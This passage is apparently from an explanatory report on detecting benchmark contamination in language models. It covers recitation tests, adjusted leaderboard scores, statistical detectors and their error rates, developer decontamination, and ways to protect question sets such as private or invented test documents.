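TriviaQA, which asks for short factual answers from memory, is the closest of the 20 to a hallucination test, and no model recited more than 0.3% of it. So the study provides little evidence that leaks currently distort this kind of test. But it doesn't rule out leaks, because a model may have seen the questions in another order or format that this prompt doesn't detect.

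Exact matching undercounts leaks in other ways too. ERNIE reproduced the question text for 98.8% of HumanEval+, but only 6.1% of the problems counted as leaked because its other solutions did not match the reference code. HumanEval+ reuses HumanEval's problems, sometimes with different reference solutions, so the model had probably memorised the older version. Exact matching would also miss a paraphrased or translated copy in the training data.

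False matches are also possible. WinoGrande consists of pairs of sentences that differ by one word, so a model given one can often produce the other. All four models "recited" 13% to 14% of it, and the paper warns against treating these matches as evidence of a leak.

This test needs a model that continues freely after its answer, which users of a commercial chatbot usually can't arrange. It is therefore most practical for models whose developers publish the base version.

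### What the score would have been without the leak

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also estimates how much each model's average score owes to leaked questions by marking every recited question wrong:

| Model | Original average | Average with recited questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.95 | 76.48 |

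Marking leaked questions wrong assumes that the model could not have answered them without the leak, which is often implausible. On OpenBookQA, this lowers ERNIE's score from 98.6% to 14.2% and moves it from first to last. ERNIE could presumably have answered most of these questions anyway, since the other three models, which recited none of the questions in full, score between 88% and 96%.

The adjustment also deducts the WinoGrande matches, although the paper doesn't classify them as leaks. These matches account for about a third of the points that DeepSeek and Hy3 lose.

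An alternative is to score only the questions the model did not recite, which can be calculated from the published figures. On OpenBookQA, ERNIE got about 97% of these questions right, almost the same as its original score. On GPQA, it got 76% of the recited questions right and 50% of the rest. The other models scored between 48% and 51% on the full GPQA set, so ERNIE's lead of at least 8 points probably came from the leak.

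Across all 20 sets, leaving out the recited questions lowers ERNIE's average only to about 84, and it stays in first place. That average is probably still too high, because if whole tests were in its training data, ERNIE had also seen many of the questions it didn't recite. The fair average is likely between 68.55 and 84, and the recitation test can't narrow that range much. There is strong evidence that ERNIE's training data contained test questions, but much weaker evidence that it is the worst of the four models.

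### Statistical detectors and training records

When a model doesn't recite anything, a tester can look for subtler traces in the probabilities the model assigns to each word, but many commercial developers don't provide those probabilities.

LLM Dataset Inference checks whether the model predicts the suspect questions better than similar questions it was not trained on. CoDeC adds one example from the test to the prompt and measures whether the model then predicts another example better. This usually helps with unfamiliar material because the added example reveals the style and vocabulary. If it often makes the model less confident, the model may have been trained on the test.

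Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested both methods and a third, Post-Hoc Dataset Inference, which generates its own comparison texts. The methods gave the right answer in 201 of 335 tests (60%) on 25 models.

The methods fail for different reasons. On one group of models with public training data, LLM Dataset Inference was right in 28 of 32 cases, but it needs comparison questions of the same kind. If they differ in difficulty or style, it can falsely indicate a leak. CoDeC flagged all 32 cases, including the 16 texts that the models had not trained on, because those texts closely resembled the training texts. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference was right in only 12 cases, since a few thousand examples are too few for it to generate realistic comparison texts.

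Later training can make detection even harder. Wang and colleagues leaked mathematics and science questions to reasoning models, then trained the models further. The further training weakened the traces that detectors rely on, but much of the improvement in scores remained. A negative result from a detector is therefore poor evidence that a model has not seen the test questions.

Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that good records of the training data are the most reliable way to tell whether a model has seen a test. Developers can search that data themselves. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes one such search, which compared later-stage training data with 30 benchmarks. A program shortlisted similar examples, and a judge then decided whether each was a copy, a paraphrase or a harmless resemblance. The developers removed 20,671 examples, which made up only about 0.09% of the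 data but matched 6.0% of the benchmark questions.

Such a search can find paraphrases and translations that exact matching misses. But the reported removals cover only the later stages of training, and a copy of a test can enter through the web text used in the first stage. Outsiders also have to trust the developer's account unless someone independent gets access to the data.

### Protecting a question set

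Keeping questions private is the simplest protection. FACTS Grounding, the part of Google's FACTS tests in which models answer from a supplied document, keeps half its questions private so that a web crawl can't pick them up.

Testing a commercial model requires sending the questions to a server run by the developer or a hosting company. The provider then sees the private questions, though not the answer key. A developer could keep the questions and have experts or a stronger model answer them. A contract can forbid this, but a tester would have trouble detecting a breach.

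Private questions are also harder for outsiders to correct. Haas and colleagues could find the dead links and ambiguous questions in SimpleQA because the whole set was public. With a private test, readers have to trust that the tester has found such faults. Publishing a sample, as Artificial Analysis does, lets others judge the questions' general quality but not find particular errors in the private ones.

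Replacing questions on a schedule limits how long a leak can affect scores. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) points out that people quickly copy new benchmarks to other sites, forums and datasets, so deleting the original file doesn't remove the questions from circulation. The useful life of a public set therefore depends on how soon developers collect data for their next models. A tester can extend it a little by using the set only for models whose training ended before the set was published.

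As with updates for changed facts, scores from different versions aren't comparable, and each new version needs its answer key checked again.

When a test requires a model to answer from documents, the tester can invent them. RepliQA uses natural-looking texts about people, places and events that don't exist. A guideline for dorvanil would work the same way. Because the drug isn't real, a model that hasn't seen the guideline before the test can give the 3 g limit only by reading it during the test or by a lucky guess. If the drug were real, the answer might already be in the model's training data.

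Invented documents avoid some other problems with real ones. The tester knows everything the collection contains, so a correct answer can't come from a page missing from it. No agency will revise the facts during the test, either.

Invented facts don't protect a test that has leaked. Of the five sets that Sun and colleagues tested, RepliQA's results changed the most after the models had trained on it. The models had no other source for the answers, so they had more to gain from the leak. The tester can reduce this risk by changing the invented facts before each round. If the dorvanil limit is 3 g in one version and 2 g in the next, a model that has memorised the old version will give the wrong answer unless it reads the new one.

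Using invented documents makes the test narrower. A model that reads an invented guideline accurately may still make up doses for real drugs when it has no document to read, so testers still need questions about the real world to measure how often that happens.
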